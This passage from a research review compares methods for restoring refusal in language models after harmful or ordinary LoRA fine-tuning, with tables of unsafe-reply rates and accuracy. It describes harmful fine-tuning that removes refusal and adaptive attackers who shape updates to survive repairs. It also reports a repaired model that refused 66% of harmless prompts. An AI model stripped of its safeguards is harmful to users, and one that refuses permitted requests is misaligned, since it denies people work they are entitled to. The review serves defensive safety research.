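| 0% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 82.9% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
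| 5% | 16.4% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 81.0% | 78.6% | 84.3% |
| 10% | 17.6% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 84.3% | 81.2% | 84.3% |
| 15% | 24.4% | 4.2% | 6.8% | 84.3% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| 20% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 83.8% | 80.0% | 82.8% |

Safe LoRA was less accurate than AsFT in every row, by up to 5.7 points, which fits the objection. But Yang and colleagues offer broken continuity only as a likely explanation, and this comparison can't isolate its effect. Projecting a layer's update also removes some of what that layer learned, which would reduce accuracy even if the layers didn't depend on one another. A better test would compare repairing a single block of layers with repairing the same number scattered through the network.

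Averaged over all five rows, 6.8% of replies were unsafe with Safe LoRA and 4.1% with AsFT. This gap comes almost entirely from the run with 20% harmful data, without which the averages are 3.5% and 3.6%. In the first row, Safe LoRA's results are identical to those of ordinary fine-tuning, probably because no matrix fell below the threshold.

### Deleting or merging the update

Ao, Dong and colleagues, in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, delete the whole update in a layer that deviates too far, so the layer returns to its aligned weights. Their method, SPLoRA, measures the distance between each update and its exact projection, $d_i=\|D_i-\hat C_iD_i\|$, and turns it into a score:

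$$u_i=\frac{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}{\mathrm{IQR}}\,(d_i-\bar d)$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average distance over all layers, IQR is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the distances, and $s_{\max}-s_{\min}$ is a range also computed from the distances. SPLoRA deletes the update if $u_i$ reaches a chosen threshold.

Ao and colleagues present this score as better suited than a cosine to matrices with very many entries. But the fraction and the average are the same for every layer in a model, so the score ranks the layers exactly as the plain distance does. If five layers have distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the average is 4, and only the last layer scores above zero.

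More importantly, SPLoRA replaces Safe LoRA's cosine with a distance. The update $\mathrm{diag}(0.6,0.8)$ from the earlier example has a cosine of 0.6 and a distance of 0.8. If the update were ten times smaller, the cosine would stay the same but the distance would fall to 0.08. Safe LoRA would treat the two updates alike, while SPLoRA would be much more likely to delete the larger one. This makes sense for safety, since a tiny update can't do much damage. However, the layers with the largest updates may also have learned the most about the task. Using the exact projection is also risky, because all the distances would be zero if $V$ had full rank in every layer.

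Ao and colleagues tested SPLoRA on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, using the same kinds of data as the Safe LoRA experiments. They also tried a version that selects layers in the same way but replaces their updates with the projections instead of deleting them. On the summarising task, this version produced the least harmful answers of all the fine-tuned models they compared. That is a little surprising, because projection keeps some of the changes fine-tuning made to a layer, while deletion removes them all. The result may be due to chance or to how the repaired layers interact with the others.

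SafeMERGE merges a deviating layer with the corresponding layer of a safe model. A merge is a weighted average, so it moves the layer only part of the way back. If the safe model were the original aligned one, merging would shrink the useful and harmful parts of the layer's update equally. With equal weights, it would reduce an update of $\mathrm{diag}(0.6,0.8)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(0.3,0.4)$, while SPLoRA would reduce it to zero and Safe LoRA to $\mathrm{diag}(0.6,0)$.

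### Retraining two layers and using them only when needed

In *SLDR*, Zhang and colleagues use LARF's scaling score to choose layers by their effect on refusal in the original model, rather than by how fine-tuning changed them. LARF picks only the layer with the highest score, but SLDR also picks the layer with the lowest score, which is usually negative. A negative score means that strengthening the layer makes the model refuse less. For example, if a model refuses 30 prompts with a layer strengthened by 20% and 50 with it weakened by 20%, the layer's score at that setting is $(30-50)/0.2=-100$.

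The method then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on the customer's data as usual.
2. Add new LoRA matrices to the two chosen layers and train them on 100 harmful requests with safe answers. Freeze everything else.
3. For each new request, decide whether to switch these matrices on.

To make this decision, SLDR compares the request with $N$ harmful and $N$ harmless reference prompts. With $r(x)$ for the vector of request $x$ at the highest-scoring layer, and $r(p_i)$ and $r(q_i)$ for those of the harmful and harmless reference prompts, the score is

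$$S(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(r(x),r(p_i)\big)-\cos\big(r(x),r(q_i)\big)\Big]$$

SLDR uses the new matrices only if the score $S(x)$ is above zero. For example, if a request has an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with the harmful prompts and 0.55 with the harmless ones, its score is $0.70 - 0.55 = 0.15$, so SLDR uses the new matrices.

Zhang and colleagues trained four models to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data:

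| Model | Unsafe replies, no repair | Unsafe replies, SLDR | Accuracy, no repair | Accuracy, SLDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.4% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 0.2% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.2% | 0.2% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 49.4% | 0.1% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

In Llama-3.1, unsafe replies stayed near zero even when harmful examples made up 90% of the fine-tuning data. Results were similar when the task was news sorting, maths or general instructions.

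These are by far the best figures of any repair here, but they provide little evidence about the choice of layers. Accuracy hardly changes because the repair is switched off when the fine-tuned model processes the film reviews. The switch could explain most of the safety result as well, since a provider that has identified a harmful request could return a fixed refusal without repairing any layers. Zhang and colleagues report that using both chosen layers helps, but the clearest test would be to leave the repair on for every request and compare the chosen pair with random pairs and with all layers.

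The switch may also be less accurate on harmless questions than on film reviews. A question about how to kill a frozen process resembles a harmful request much more closely than a film review does, and SLDR classifies it at a layer chosen for its effect on the refusal of alarming words. One advantage over a fixed probe is that the reference vectors come from the repaired model, so they reflect any shift that fine-tuning caused. The switch helps only if a provider runs the model, since anyone with the weights can leave it out.

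### Removing the strongest part of every update

Lee and colleagues tested a repair that treats all layers alike. Any update can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength:

$$D=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

A LoRA update of rank 16 has at most 16 of these patterns. The repair removes the two strongest from every matrix that fine-tuning changed. In four models briefly trained on harmful examples, this restored coherent refusal to 76–100%. Removing two random patterns instead never raised it above 26%, though doing so also removes less of the update.

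How well restoring selected layers works depends heavily on how the model was fine-tuned. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned with LoRA on all seven matrices in each layer, restoration brought refusal back to 85% after one pass over the harmful data, 71% after three and 34% after eight. Refusal stayed at zero when an attacker had prepared for the restoration.

Restoring refusal can also undo much of what the model learned during fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 on ordinary instructions mixed with 5% to 35% harmful examples, then removed only as many patterns as they needed to restore at least 80% of the original refusal. Judged by the probability they assigned to reference answers, the repaired models kept 98% of what they had learned. But when they generated their own answers, they kept only 28% of the gain in Rouge-L. A study that measured only the probability of reference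 answers would miss most of this loss.

### Does the projection do more than shrink the update?

Removing part of an update also makes it smaller, and a smaller update does less damage whatever its direction. To separate the effect of changing direction from that of reducing size, Lee and colleagues compared a projection similar to Safe LoRA's with plain shrinkage in Llama-3.1-8B. The shrinkage control multiplied each matrix's update by a constant that made it the same size as the projected update. In the two-by-two example, projection gives $\mathrm{diag}(0.6,0)$ and the control gives $\mathrm{diag}(0.36,0.48)$. Both have size 0.6, but only the projection changes the direction.

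Their $C$ divides $VV^\top$ by the square of $V$'s largest singular value, $\sigma_1(V)^2$, so $C$ can never enlarge an update. In the main comparison, they set the threshold to 1, which meant repairing every matrix. Both methods then shrank the update to between 8% and 17% of its original size.

The comparison covered two kinds of ordinary harmful fine-tuning and two attackers who designed their updates to survive removal of the strongest patterns. The table shows coherent refusal after each repair.

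| Harmful fine-tuning | No repair | Projection | Equal shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attention matrices, 3 passes | 0% | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Ordinary, all seven matrices, 5 passes | 0% | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| First adaptive attacker | 0% | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Second adaptive attacker | 2–6% | 92–94% | 92–94% |

After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the projection clearly did more than shrink the update, so the directions in $V$ matter. But shrinkage alone also restored a good deal of refusal. Researchers who compared Safe LoRA only with an unrepaired model would attribute all of the restored refusal to the projection, including the part that shrinkage alone can restore.

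Against the adaptive attackers, the projection worked very well, but no better than shrinkage. This is probably because the attackers' updates were small to begin with, a little over a third the size of those from the longer ordinary training. When a repair removes most of such an update, what remains may be too weak to suppress refusal, whatever its direction. The attackers had also prepared for a different repair, so these results don't show whether someone who knows how Safe LoRA works could get round it, which Hsu and colleagues acknowledge may be possible.

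Repairing only selected matrices was much less effective. At a threshold of 0.7, the projection restored refusal to 52–80% after the longer ordinary training, but only to 6–12% after the shorter one. At 0.5, it restored at most 4% in either case. These thresholds are comparable with those in Safe LoRA, because the cosine doesn't depend on how $C$ is scaled. The threshold of 0.35 that worked for Llama-2 on mixed data would therefore restore almost nothing here, because it would select no matrices that 0.5 didn't.

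The drawback of repairing every matrix is that it removes at least 83% of the fine-tuning update. The models in this comparison were trained only on harmful examples, so the results don't show how much of what a model learned for a customer's task would remain.

### Checking that the repaired model still answers harmless requests

A repair can also restore refusal by making the model refuse too much. Lee and colleagues saw this when they added the direction that refusal depends on in the original model back into the damaged model's residual stream, across a range of layers, while the model was running.

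In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting restored refusal of harmful requests to only 37%, compared with 92% in the original model. In Qwen2.5-14B, one setting restored it to 98%, almost the same as the original's 99%. But the repaired Qwen model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts, none of which the original had refused, and a test using only harmful requests would have missed this.

Removing the two strongest patterns from the weights did not increase over-refusal in a similar test. Averaged over 12 runs in three models, the repaired models refused 0.8% of harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 3.5% for the original models. Hsu and colleagues measured task performance and conversation quality after Safe LoRA. Those tests would probably reveal a model that refused two-thirds of all requests, but they could easily miss a smaller increase in over-refusal, particularly if it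 affected only requests that sound dangerous.

### Comparing repairs at a useful level of task performance

Safety and task performance both depend on how long a model trains, how large each update is and which matrices training can change. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that many safety studies choose these settings arbitrarily, whereas a developer would choose the ones that gave the best results on the task. They propose that safety researchers do the same. Otherwise, a repaired model might look safe because it learned very little from fine-tuning.

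They applied this idea to Safe LoRA with four small models and four harmless tasks. They trained each model on each task with four LoRA settings and five passes over the data, and kept the most accurate version with and without Safe LoRA. Llama Guard then judged the replies to 1,840 unsafe questions. The table gives the results for the two larger models. Before fine-tuning, 5.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 6.8% of Qwen3-8B's were unsafe.

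| Model | Task | Accuracy, LoRA → Safe LoRA | Unsafe replies, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | School maths | 68.5% → 67.8% | 6.9% → 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Science with reasoning | 74.1% → 69.9% | 3.6% → 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple-choice science | 85.6% → 85.6% | 6.5% → 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes/no questions | 90.8% → 90.7% | 7.8% → 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | School maths | 76.8% → 81.6% | 7.0% → 5.9% |
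| Qwen3-8B | Science with reasoning | 77.7% → 75.9% | 5.7% → 9.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Multiple-choice science | 91.0% → 91.8% | 35.8% → 18.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes/no questions | 91.3% → 90.9% | 7.1% → 8.2% |

Safe LoRA reduced unsafe replies in 11 of the 16 combinations and increased them in five, although two of these differences were negligible. Accuracy fell in 11 combinations, rose in four and stayed the same in one. The benefit is much less consistent than the original paper suggests. Training on harmless data had done little damage to many of these models, so Safe LoRA often had little to repair.

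The large safety improvement for Qwen3-8B after training on multiple-choice science is also misleading, because Llama Guard wrongly rated single-letter replies unsafe after this kind of training. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Safe LoRA made the replies more coherent, so part of the apparent safety gain may have come from Llama Guard making fewer mistakes. They recommend reporting perplexity alongside any safety score to reveal this problem.

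After fine-tuning on school maths, the safest Safe LoRA version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to only 2.5% of the safety test questions. But its maths accuracy was 49.7%, only slightly above the 45.9% it had before fine-tuning, so it kept only about a sixth of the accuracy gain from ordinary LoRA. Ranking by safety alone would still place it above the version with 67.8% accuracy.

Even at a fixed level of accuracy, safety comparisons can give different results on different sets of unsafe questions. After ordinary LoRA training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. A developer who tested only on SORRY-Bench would see no loss of safety to repair.
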